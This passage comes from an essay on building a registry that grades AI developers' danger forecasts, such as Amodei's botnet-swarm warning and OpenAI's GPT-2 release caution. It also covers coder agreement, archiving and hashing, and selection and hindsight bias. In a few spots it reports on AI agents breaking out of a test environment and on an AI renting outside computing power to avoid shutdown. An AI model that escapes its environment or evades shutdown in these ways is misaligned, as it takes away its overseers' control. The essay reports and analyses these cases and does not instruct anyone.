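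The phrase about guardrails belongs to the last part of his sentence, on how the damage would grow afterwards. The compilers should record that part as a separate entry, a conditional warning with no time window. If they attached the guardrail condition to the main forecast, anyone could excuse a failed forecast by pointing to a new safeguard.

The window is a range because Amodei is unsure when the ability will arrive. If it arrives in January 2027, it will presumably still exist in March, so an early arrival should count as a hit. The probability should stay blank because "my worry" could mean 5% or 60%, and if the compilers chose a number, they would be scoring their own guess.

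The resolution criteria are the hardest field. In Sabin (2026), in *The agents that could take over the internet — or not*, Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify says the more useful question is what "take over" means operationally. Read literally, "the entire internet" includes every isolated network and switched-off laptop, and the forecast can't come true. If a few million machines were enough, the Conficker worm would have qualified in 2009 without any AI. A workable test has to fall somewhere in between, for example:

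- **Hit:** by 12 September 2027, AI agents have held at least 100 million devices for 30 days despite efforts to remove them, or an independent evaluator with access to a developer's strongest models concludes from realistic tests that a swarm could do this.
- **Miss:** evaluators with that access test the strongest models near the deadline and conclude that a swarm couldn't.
- **Annulled:** nobody with that access publishes a conclusion by the end of 2027.

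The 100 million is arbitrary, but a number fixed in 2026 is much better than one chosen after the deadline. The compilers could also send the draft to Amodei and ask whether it matches what he meant. The second route to a hit is important because, if only an actual takeover counted, the registry would test a forecast of harm that Amodei didn't make. This route may also be practical, since Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, according to Amodei's November essay, and Franzen reports that Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI.

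### How the press changed the claim

Most people read about the forecast in a news story. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development*, wrote that swarms of rogue agents could take over the internet "in as little as six months". This version leaves out "my worry", the word "capable" and the later end of the range. A reader who saw only this version might conclude in March 2027 that the forecast had failed, although the full range would run for another six months.

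TechSpot's headline, *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026), replaced the time window with "soon", which has no end date. Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) changed the ability to that of an AI "leading a swarm", which suggests that one AI is in control. Franzen quoted the whole sentence under a headline that shortened it, while Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* kept both "could be capable" and "persistent botnet" in its headline.

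Eleven days after the essay, Ortutay (2026) put the potential damage at "billions of dollars" in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*. A swarm that caused $5 billion in damage would fit that description but fall far short of Amodei's. News stories have to shorten things, so none of these reporters was being especially careless, but a registry built from their stories would contain several different forecasts, only one of which Amodei made.

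### What the doubters doubted

Security experts criticised the forecast almost immediately. Dhamani told Sabin that taking over the whole internet was nearly impossible and very expensive, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei hadn't shown how it would get from concept to reality.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, questioned whether the botnet could persist. An ordinary botnet runs on its victims' machines at little cost, but an AI swarm needs a model and a lot of computing power. The developer of a commercial model can cut off access, and attackers who use an open-source model have to pay for the computing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Ortutay that the smartest models need massive data centres, so few places could host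 a runaway copy. He would take the fear more seriously if there were evidence that models could copy themselves onto other systems.

Others doubted the premise. Vishal Misra of Columbia University told Ortutay that the Hugging Face agents did what their training rewarded, in a badly secured test environment. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, blamed negligence. They may well be right about July, but the forecast is about what a swarm could do, and a swarm that escapes through negligence can still be dangerous.

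Amodei had some support too. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could cause many billions of dollars in damage today by compromising just a few widely used software providers. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on the risks of new technologies, described to Ortutay how an AI system might rent computing power elsewhere so that its developer couldn't shut it down.

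Madduluri and Dhamani could both turn out to be right. A swarm might do $200 billion in damage through three software companies and never control more than a small part of the internet. That would not be a hit under the criteria above, although many people would feel Amodei had been vindicated. The compilers could reduce this problem by giving the damage figure its own entry.

### Whose code, and how likely?

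An older forecast by Amodei shows what happens when nobody settles such points in advance. Its window has closed and several people have graded it, though it isn't a danger claim, since writing code is not in itself a harm. At the March 2025 event, Amodei spoke of a world in which "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months." The window ran from June to September 2025. He added that in twelve months AI "may" be writing essentially all code.

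Amodei didn't say whose code his forecast covered. Some readers thought the words "what we are finding", just before the forecast, limited it to Anthropic. Others replied that the phrase only means "we are learning", and that "the code" without a qualifier means everyone's. Amodei's later comments didn't settle it. In October 2025 he said that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at a number of companies it worked with. When asked whether he meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, he said that it was true on many teams, but "not uniformly".

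Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, investigated this in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* He charitably took the forecast to be about Anthropic alone and counted lines merged into shared code, leaving out single-use scripts. He concluded that AI wrote roughly half of the merged code, and 90% only on a minority of teams. Some of his evidence came from private conversations with Anthropic employees, so outsiders can't fully check it. Kahn gives a figure of 20% to 40% for most other businesses.

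| Reading of "the code" | AI's share in autumn 2025 or soon after | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | 20–40% at most businesses | Miss |
| Merged code at Anthropic | About 50% | Miss |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Unclear |
| Merged code on some Anthropic teams | About 90% | Hit |

Kahn also misremembered the forecast, writing that Amodei had predicted AI would write "up to 90%" of code within "six to nine months". Adding "up to" makes the forecast very hard to fail, because 20% would also satisfy it. Changing the timeframe to "six to nine months" moves the deadline from September to December 2025.

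The numbers kept rising after the deadline. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted prominent engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI who said AI now wrote all of their code. In March, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited the forecast, which the blogger had saved for a year expecting to laugh at it, and concluded that 90% might well be true of all code written that day. But AI was also producing programs that nobody would otherwise have written. If people write as much code as before and AI adds ten times that amount, AI's share is 91% even though it has replaced no human-written code.

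In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was producing "most of the code at major AI companies", a narrower claim than the original. The AI Forecast Ledger is a small website that stores a test, archived sources and a history of changes for each prediction. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the 90% forecast as missed. That grade seems right to me only on the two readings in the table that most people would find natural, and a forecast that came true late still counts as a miss.

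The probability was also unclear. Greenblatt guessed that "three to six months" implied a median of about four and a half months, and so around a 65% chance that the event would happen within six. On that basis, he thought he would have won "a little over 1 bit" from Amodei, where one bit means having given twice as much probability to what actually happened. Amodei would have given a miss a 35% chance, so Greenblatt must have had a little over 70% in mind for himself. This modest win depends on a 65% figure that Amodei never stated. Greenblatt also worried that grading such forecasts would discourage executives from making specific ones, and promised to praise those who did.

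### "Powerful AI" by early 2027

Anthropic's best-known forecast is that "powerful AI" will arrive by about early 2027. The term refers to systems that surpass Nobel Prize winners in most fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of fast copies. The forecast doesn't include a harm, but Amodei devoted his January essay to the risks of these systems, so the registry should link the forecast to the warnings that depend on it.

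In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from autumn 2025, Greenblatt found that Anthropic had worded its forecast of powerful AI inconsistently. In a blog post about its March 2025 recommendations to the White House, Anthropic wrote "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, but in the submission it wrote only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The blog post cited an essay by Amodei, who had written that powerful AI might come as early as 2026 or take much longer. "We expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while "could" might mean 25%. Greenblatt assumed a probability of about 50%.

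To make the forecast testable, he listed three things that powerful AI should be able to do:

- carry out all or nearly all AI research and development without human help, at least as fast as people would
- do nearly all the remote scientific research and development work of any one company or lab, in most of the relevant fields
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

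Greenblatt would call the forecast false if AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027. He gave powerful AI by early 2027 a probability of about 6%. His test is precise about what counts as failure but less clear about success, so the compilers will need a further rule if AI can do the first and not the others. They could reasonably judge the forecast by the first alone, since Greenblatt thought the forecast most clearly implied it.

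He also worked backwards from March 2027 to find the milestones the forecast required. AI would have to make research engineers about five times faster by September 2026 and do virtually all research engineering itself by December. He expected a speed-up of only about 1.75 times by the end of the year. Anthropic never endorsed his milestones.

As of early December 2026, Greenblatt's forecast has almost seven months left to run. Progress has accelerated since he wrote it. In September, Amodei reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported in November one group's claim that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as the year before. Greenblatt had estimated that even making engineers ten times faster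 might speed up overall progress by only 70%, so a doubling would be remarkable if AI caused all of it, but extra chips and staff may explain part of it.

Amodei's November essay, however, proposes speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which implies that people still do some of the research. So by his account, AI probably hadn't passed the first test. Greenblatt's 6% also predates the acceleration, so quoting it as a current estimate would be misleading.

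Amodei has given other dates. According to Kahn, he predicted in January 2026 that AI would be as capable as all humans within two years. In June he thought powerful AI was likely if scaling continued for another year or two. Fortune reported that he also said in January that AI might be six to twelve months from doing most or all of software engineering, which gives the registry an earlier checkpoint in January 2027. The registry should record each of these predictions as a new entry and leave the original entry's window unchanged, because replacing an earlier date with a later one would hide a missed forecast.

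### Would two coders agree?

All these decisions depend on coders, the people or AI models that apply the registry's rules. If two coders often disagree about what counts as a danger claim, the hit rate partly reflects who did the coding. To measure this, the compilers can have two coders work through the same statements separately. Suppose they read 100:

| | Coder B includes | Coder B excludes |
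|---|---|---|
| **Coder A includes** | 30 | 10 |
| **Coder A excludes** | 10 | 50 |

They agree on 80 of the 100, but they would agree on some even if they chose at random. Each coder includes 40% of the statements. By chance, both would include a statement 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time and both would exclude it 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.52. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders achieved:

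κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In 1977, the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed calling values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". Researchers who classify texts often want at least 0.80 before they rely on the results.

With an agreement score of 0.58, the choice of coder could change the registry's main finding. Each coder would list 40 claims, but only 30 would be on both lists. Suppose 12 of the shared claims turn out to be hits, along with 8 of the 10 that only Coder A included and 2 of the 10 that only Coder B included. Coder A's hit rate would be 20/40, or 50%, and Coder B's would be 14/40, or 35%. Before anyone knows the outcomes, the coders should discuss the 20 statements they disagreed on, rewrite the rules that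 caused the disagreements, and test the new rules on fresh statements. They should do the same for how they classify the kind of claim, since "could" makes it easy to confuse a capability with a harm.

Kappa also depends on how common danger claims are. Suppose only about one statement in twenty qualifies. Of 100 statements, both coders include 3, both exclude 93, and each includes 2 that the other excludes. They agree 96% of the time, but they would agree 90.5% of the time by chance, so kappa is again 0.58. The compilers should therefore publish the full table of agreements next to the kappa. Even a high kappa wouldn't prove that the coders are right, because two coders who had read only Berkowitz's version of Amodei's warning could agree perfectly on a claim that Amodei didn't make.

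## How are the wording and date fixed before the outcome is known?

Coders need the speaker's own words to judge the right claim, and those words are easily lost. People trace the most familiar warning in the 2026 dispute, that GPT-2 was "too dangerous to release", to an announcement that doesn't contain it.

### What OpenAI wrote about GPT-2

OpenAI published its announcement, *Better language models and their implications*, on 14 February 2019. It wrote that it was withholding the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and the word "dangerous" doesn't appear anywhere in the text. OpenAI said it could imagine people using such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It called the decision an experiment and added that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

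By lunchtime the next day, The Independent had published a stronger version, *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). The article's opening sentence repeats the headline's claim, but none of its OpenAI passages contains it. The Verge repeated the claim nine months later in *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019). In 2026, The Decoder put the headline writer's summary, "too dangerous to release", in quotation marks as something OpenAI had declared, and surprisetalk linked to a 2019 Slate article under a title in which OpenAI "says" it.

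Someone at OpenAI may have used the phrase to a reporter, but the compilers would need that interview, with the speaker's name and the date, before they could enter the phrase in the registry.

A registry would enter the GPT-2 announcement as an official OpenAI statement and leave it out of Dario Amodei's personal record. Amodei helped write it, as Marcus points out, but he was one of seven authors and no sentence in it is his alone, so it doesn't show that he personally called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. The other authors included Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who also went on to help found Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever and Miles Brundage, who stayed at OpenAI for years.

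OpenAI released the full model that November, on the 5th according to Synced (2019). OpenAI reported that people rated the full model's writing 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, barely more than the 6.72 for the next size down. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had got GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism by fine-tuning it, or training it further on selected texts. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone. OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

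The verdict depends on which claim one grades. The Middlebury experiment makes the claim that people could use GPT-2 to produce propaganda a hit. The claim that they would do so on a large scale looks like a miss, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. OpenAI wrote "so far" before the full model was public, and conceded that it couldn't know of every threat. On the other hand, by August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, so people could have misused copies other than OpenAI's. Nobody can grade "too dangerous to release", because nobody specified how much harm would be too much.

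A developer's later account cannot replace the original wording either. In March 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and attributed it to an old assumption that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reported that Brundage, who had since left the company, accused it of rewriting history. He insisted that the GPT-2 launch "was 100% consistent" with OpenAI's later practice of releasing models gradually and learning from each step.

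The February text doesn't fully support either of them. OpenAI gave misuse as its reason and mentioned no sudden leap, which favours Brundage. But it announced no plan to release larger versions in stages, and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. The staged release first appears in a May 2019 update, and by November OpenAI was calling it "our original staged release plan".

OpenAI put the May update on the same web page as the announcement, under the February date. The update has its own heading, but a coder who copied a sentence from it could still misdate it by three months. OpenAI also changed its figure for the small version's size, from 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in May to 124 million in August.

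On the day the announcement appeared, latkes (2019) quoted several sentences from it in a post on the forum MetaFilter, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*. Those sentences match the current page, which is good evidence that OpenAI hasn't altered them, but the post doesn't cover the rest of the page. OpenAI's longer report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), is much easier to cite safely because it has numbered versions dated 24 August and 13 November.

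### How medicine dealt with the same problem

The best model for prospective entries is the registration of clinical trials. A trial usually measures many outcomes, such as deaths, pain and days in hospital. Suppose a drug does nothing, and researchers measure 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

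If researchers can choose a drug trial's main outcome after seeing the results, a useless drug will look effective almost two times in three. A compiler who decides only after the events which reading of a warning to grade has the same freedom.

Researchers did change outcomes after planning their trials. *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* cites two comparisons of trial plans with the published articles. In one, the main outcomes differed in 40% of trials, and in the other, 62% of articles had changed, added or dropped at least one main outcome. Statistically significant outcomes were about three times as likely as others to be published.

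Some trials were never published. In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) complained that registration was largely voluntary and that registries held only a small proportion of trials. Its 11 member journals announced that they would consider a trial only if the researchers had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. According to *Evidence of selective reporting bias in hematology journals*, the main US registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, grew from 13,153 trials to 22,714 within a month of the policy taking effect.

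Registration didn't stop researchers from switching outcomes, though. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) followed five leading medical journals that had endorsed reporting standards meant to prevent switching. For each new trial, the team compared the outcomes in the registry or the trial's plan with those in the article. If the researchers had changed the outcomes without declaring it, the team wrote to the journal to ask for a correction.

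The team checked 67 trials that the journals published between October 2015 and January 2016, and 58 of them needed a letter. The journals published only 23 of those letters. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that the trials' researchers had left out 354 outcomes they had promised to report and silently added 357 new ones, about five of each per trial. These totals include both main and minor outcomes, so many of the switches probably made no difference to a trial's conclusion.

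COMPare was possible only because the earlier versions were public, but someone still had to compare the versions. A registry of danger claims needs the same check. Whenever the compilers reach a verdict, someone outside the team should compare the resolution criteria they applied with the criteria they stored, and publish any differences. The compilers therefore have to preserve the criteria as carefully as the quotation. If they stored Amodei's sentence about botnets word for word but did not store a definition of "taking over", they could decide in September 2027 what Amodei had to get right.

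### Storing a claim

There are five steps, and each covers a weakness in the others.

| Step | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Save the page or recording | The compilers have the words in context | Whether they edited the copy |
| Make a transcript with time marks | Anyone can find the words in the recording | Whether a broadcaster cut the interview |
| Capture the page in two independent archives | An outside body found this text at this address on this date | When the text first appeared |
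| Compute a cryptographic hash | The file is the same as when the compilers published the hash | Whether the file was genuine to begin with |
| Get a third party to timestamp the hash | The file existed by that time | Whether the developer ever published it |

The compilers should save the complete page with its images and take a screenshot, because a plain-text copy can miss content that the browser fetches separately. A plain-text copy of the GPT-2 announcement, for example, has the word "Loading..." where the sample texts and some of the results should be.

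An interview transcript should include about a minute on either side of the claim, because nearby words can change its meaning, as "what we are finding" did for some readers of Amodei's forecast about code. Someone also has to check an automatic transcript against the recording, because a missing "may" can turn a possibility into a prediction.

The words on an archived page appeared there no later than the capture date, and possibly much earlier. For example, the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, has a copy of the ICMJE's 2004 statement that dates from June 2012. To establish when a claim was made from a capture alone, the compilers therefore need to capture the page within hours of its publication. For older claims, they can look for someone who quoted the words at the time, as latkes did.

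A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common method SHA-256 turns a file of any length into 64 characters, and changing a single comma changes the hash completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The choice of method matters because in 2017 researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDFs with the same hash using an older method, SHA-1.

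A hash matches only exact copies of a file. Two people who download the same interview at different video qualities will get different hashes, even if neither has tampered with anything. The compilers therefore have to keep the exact file they hashed, and a mismatch with someone else's copy isn't evidence of fraud.

The compilers could calculate a hash today and claim they did it last year, so they need someone else to date it. They send the hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs both without seeing the file. A free alternative, OpenTimestamps, combines many people's hashes and records the result in the Bitcoin blockchain, so its users don't have to trust any single company. Its times are accurate only to within a few hours, but that is enough for claims with windows of months or years.

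This still leaves an opening for a dishonest compiler. Someone could write ten contradictory tests for one warning, timestamp them all, and later reveal only the test that gave the result they wanted. To prevent this, the compilers can publish one hash a day for the whole registry, and include the previous day's hash in the calculation:

*r*ₜ = *H*(*r*ₜ₋₁ ‖ *E*ₜ)

Here *H* is the hash function, *E*ₜ is everything the compilers added or changed on day *t*, and ‖ means joining the two. If the compilers quietly remove an entry from March, the hashes from that day on will no longer match the ones they published. They can still correct mistakes, but only by adding a dated public correction.

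These steps only stop people from changing a claim or its test later without leaving a trace. They don't show that the claim is important or that the test is fair.

### Pages that disappear or change

*When Online Content Disappears* (Pew Research Center, 2024) found that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were gone by October 2023, as were 8% of those from 2023 itself. A registry has to last about a decade, since that is the period Evan Hubinger's estimate of the risk of extinction covers. Pew sampled the web in general, and large companies probably keep their announcements online for longer than average. The GPT-2 announcement is still online after more than seven years.

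Social media posts are more easily lost. Pew also followed a sample of posts on Twitter, now X, and found that almost one in five had disappeared from public view within a few months. Most disappeared because the whole account was gone or had become private, but some users had deleted a single post. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, deleted a post saying that GPT-5 had solved ten open mathematical problems, after mathematicians pointed out that the model had found existing solutions. His post boasted of an achievement, but an executive could delete a failed warning about danger just as easily.

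The compilers should keep a deleted claim, note when it disappeared, and still grade it. If they dropped deleted claims, the registry would probably lose wrong claims faster than correct ones. A screenshot alone is weak evidence because anyone can fake one, so the compilers need to archive posts before anyone has a reason to delete them.

Archives can also miss news articles. In January 2026, Nieman Lab reported that more than 200 news sites, including The New York Times, were blocking at least one of the Internet Archive's page-collecting crawlers. Publishers feared that AI companies would use the archive to get their articles. The blocking affects interviews and insiders' remarks more than company documents, because a newspaper's page may be the only public source for an interview or remark. If no archive can capture an article, the compilers can store a private copy, publish its hash and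 quote the relevant sentence. Outsiders would then have to find the article themselves to check the quotation.

An archive can also alter its captures. Many people used archive.today because it often captured pages that the Internet Archive couldn't. In February 2026 Ars Technica reported that English Wikipedia had blacklisted the site and begun removing about 695,000 links to it. The site had been using visitors' browsers to flood a blogger's website with traffic, and Wikipedia's editors then found that it had inserted the blogger's name into some captures. The known alterations served a personal feud, so most of the site's captures may well be accurate, but outsiders can't tell which ones. A registry therefore shouldn't use archive.today as one of its two archives.

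The Internet Archive has a far better reputation, but cyberattacks took it offline for days in October 2024. A second archive therefore helps with outages as well as tampering. The two have to be independent, so a service that copies its pages from the Wayback Machine doesn't count.

Companies also revise their policies without announcing it. In January 2024 The Intercept noticed that OpenAI had removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had taken down a page about its safety commitments to the Biden administration, a change first spotted by a watchdog group, the Midas Project. Anthropic said it still stood by the commitments. Both changes came to light because outsiders happened to be watching those pages.

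A registry could monitor developers' policies by saving each page daily, extracting the policy's text and comparing it with the previous version. This is better than comparing hashes of whole pages, which would raise frequent false alarms because a new menu or cookie notice changes the hash.

A policy revision can make earlier claims hard to interpret even when the developer announces it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) described changes that included dropping persuasion from the policy's risk categories and reducing its danger levels to two, High and Critical. OpenAI had rated earlier models "Medium" for some risks, and readers won't find that rating in the current policy. The company calls the framework "a living document" and expects to keep changing it. The compilers should therefore store a copy of the policy version behind each claim, as well as naming it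 in the entry, and grade the claim against that copy.

### What to do with late entries

A strict registry would exclude any claim that it hadn't recorded in time. Medical editors have already argued about a similar rule for clinical trials. Habibzadeh (2011), in *Clinical trial registration*, asked what an editor should do with a good trial that nobody had registered. The rules require the editor to reject it, but they exist so that all trials get reported, and rejecting this one may leave it unreported. *Tackling Publication Bias and Selective Reporting in Health Informatics Research* records that the ICMJE's journals initially made some allowance for this, giving trials already enrolling patients before July 2005 until 13 September of that year to register.

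The case for accepting late entries is stronger in a registry of danger claims than in a trial registry. A researcher who fails to register a trial has broken a known rule, but OpenAI had no registry to notify when it made its claims about GPT-2 in 2019. If the compilers refused late entries, they would lose those claims and every other claim that came true or failed before they started compiling. They should admit such claims, mark them as retrospective and analyse them separately.

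An entry should count as prospective only if the compilers timestamped both the quotation and its resolution criteria before anyone could know the outcome. The wording of the GPT-2 announcement is fairly secure, but anyone who writes resolution criteria for it today knows what happened in November 2019, so its entry would not be prospective.

Claims whose windows are still open fall in between. If a compiler enters Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of powerful AI now, in December 2026, the entry is prospective because the outcome is still unknown, but 21 months of evidence have made the outcome much easier to guess. The registry should therefore date both the claim and the entry, so that users can exclude entries made late in the window. Similarly, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials in medical journals, requires researchers to state the registry's name,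 the trial's number and the date of registration.

Suppose a registry has graded 40 prospective claims, of which 12 were hits, and 20 retrospective claims, of which 14 were hits. The hit rates are 30% and 70%. Pooling them gives 26 out of 60, or 43%, and that figure would rise further if enthusiasts sent in more old warnings they already knew had come true. Those additions wouldn't change the 30% rate, so that is the rate to publish first.

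## How does the choice of entries distort the record?

Two people can quote and grade the same company's warnings without error and still reach opposite conclusions, if one is more likely to list warnings that came true and the other is more likely to list ones that didn't.

### Two lists from the same 200 claims

Let *p* be the chance that a hit enters the list and *q* the chance that a miss does. If "odds" means hits divided by misses, then on average

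odds in the list = true odds × *p*/*q*

Suppose developers have made 200 claims, of which 40 came true (hits) and 160 did not (misses). The actual hit rate is 20%, and the actual odds of a hit are 40/160, or 0.25. A critic who favors failed warnings records 5% of the hits and 30% of the misses. An admirer records 60% of the hits and 5% of the misses.

| Compiler | Hits recorded | Misses recorded | *p*/*q* | Hit rate in the list |
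|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 2 of 40 | 48 of 160 | 1/6 | 4% |
| Admirer | 24 of 40 | 8 of 160 | 12 | 75% |
| Someone who records everything | 40 of 40 | 160 of 160 | 1 | 20% |

Only the ratio *p*/*q* matters. A compiler who found 5% of the claims, with hits and misses equally likely to turn up, would expect 2 hits and 8 misses, which gives the true rate of 20%. The critic has five times as many entries but is much further off. A confidence interval doesn't reveal the problem. For 2 hits in 50, a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 14% and excludes the true rate, because the calculation accounts for random variation but assumes that *p* and *q* are equal.

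Small preferences at successive stages also multiply. Before a claim reaches a registry, a developer has to publish it, a reporter may have to cover it, and a compiler has to find it. If each stage favours misses by 1.5 to 1, misses are 3.4 times as likely as hits to be included, and a true hit rate of 20% looks like 7%.

Nobody knows *p* and *q* for a real list, but readers can use the formula to test how sensitive a result is to selection. Suppose half the entries are hits, and neither hits nor misses were more than three times as likely as the other to be included. The true rate then lies between 25% and 75%. The range to allow depends on what drives the selection.

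### Memory for vivid cases

People who argue about old warnings usually start with the ones they remember. Marcus introduced the GPT-2 case by asking, "Anyone remember 2019?" Seven years later, his readers would remember only a few of that year's warnings.

Whether people remember hits or misses better may depend on whether the warnings had dates. *Effect of Temporal Focus on the Recall of Expectancy-Consistent and Expectancy-Inconsistent Information* (Madey and Gilovich, 1993) reports four experiments on this. People who expected something without knowing when it would happen remembered confirming events better than contradicting ones, while those who knew when to look had more balanced memories. An undated warning never has a day on which it visibly fails, so people may notice it only if it comes true. The GPT-2 warning had no date, but the full release in November 2019 gave everyone an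 occasion to check it, which may be why people remember it as a failure.

Udeogu, Frankenstein and colleagues (2022) also found, in *Predicting and remembering the behaviors of social targets*, that students remembered people's behaviour better when it matched their predictions. The 32 students learned about the personalities of 40 strangers, predicted how each would behave in imagined situations, and then read what the person "actually" did. But the researchers also cite meta-analyses in which people generally remembered information better if it contradicted what they knew about someone. Compilers therefore can't apply a fixed correction for memory bias, because they don't know its direction.

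Fame also distorts comparisons between speakers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 82,000 predictions from 284 experts over about 20 years. He called those who fit everything into one big idea "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many small ones "foxes". He told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs would be over-represented among the people who made the most far-sighted predictions of the past 50 years, but that their overall record was clearly worse. His example was Winston Churchill. People remember that Churchill warned about Nazi Germany from 1933, but forget that he was just as adamant about India and once compared Gandhi to Hitler.

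Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to Warwick Business School, where Denrell worked, the forecasters who had big successes by going against the consensus had the worst long-term records.

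Suppose a financial crisis begins in 5 of 100 quarters. A forecaster who predicts a crisis every quarter gets all five right. A more careful forecaster predicts four crises and gets two right. The first has more successes to point to, but only 5% of those predictions were correct, compared with 50% of the second's. One striking correct prediction by an AI executive therefore means little until readers know how many similar warnings that executive has issued.

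### Hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable after it has happened. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 with short accounts of unfamiliar episodes, such as a nineteenth-century war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who knew how an episode had ended rated that outcome as more likely than people who didn't. When he asked people who knew the outcome to answer as if they didn't, they still answered more like those who did.

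An earlier study, *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), is closer to the compiler's situation. Fischhoff and Beyth asked students in Israel to estimate the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the visits, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates. For events they believed had happened, about three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though the increase falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

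According to the line Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, a student who had given an event a 10% chance and later believed it had happened would remember having said about 58%. Ordinary forgetting also raises low remembered estimates, but across all events 10% became only about 18%.

For events that the students believed hadn't happened, only 57% erred in the expected direction, which is not clearly above chance. If people remember AI warnings in the same way, an event will make them remember earlier warnings as stronger than they were, while a non-event will distort their memories much less. This would raise *p* in a registry that relies on people's recollections.

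*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) reviews a field of more than 800 papers and distinguishes three forms of the bias, in which people misremember what they predicted, come to see the outcome as inevitable, or believe they personally could have foreseen it. The description of the Hugging Face break-in as "the world's most predictable thing" sounds like the second form. Roese and Vohs report that a good story strengthens the bias, and that even a surprising event can produce it if people find a neat explanation afterwards. The neat explanation for the break-in is that the models were looking for material related to their test.

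Roese and Vohs also distinguish hindsight bias from learning. OpenAI should use what the break-in revealed to plan its next test, but a coder deciding whether a vague remark from 2024 predicted the break-in should ignore that knowledge, which is much harder. Roese and Vohs suggest that thinking about other possible causes of an event can help.

The evidence is less solid than 800 papers might suggest. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 study, of which two failed. In the successful one, which had 890 participants, knowing the outcome shifted the average judgement by 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people in Brazil and found a shift of only 0.12. These replications don't directly contradict the Nixon study, because they used stories about strangers, while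 the Nixon study tested people's memory of their own forecasts. But they make it hard to say how much hindsight would distort a registry. The best protection is to rely on stored quotations rather than memory, since a stored quotation doesn't change after the outcome is known.

### What reporters print and searches find

Reporters usually choose which warnings to cover before anyone knows the outcome, but they can still favour a type of claim that comes true less often. Tetlock told WNYC Studios that hedgehogs give better sound bites because they make unequivocal predictions, while foxes add "but" and "however". In a passage of his book quoted in Stafforini's *quotes balance foxes and hedgehogs*, Tetlock gives a modest correlation of 0.28 between balanced thinking and staying out of the limelight. He adds that overconfident experts may also seek attention.

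Suppose 100 of the 200 claims are modest and 30 of those come true, while the other 100 are extreme and 10 of those come true. Newspapers cover 10 of the modest claims and 50 of the extreme ones, choosing at random within each type. On average, 8 of those 60 claims come true, so the hit rate is 13% in the press but 20% among all the claims, even though no reporter knew how any claim would turn out.

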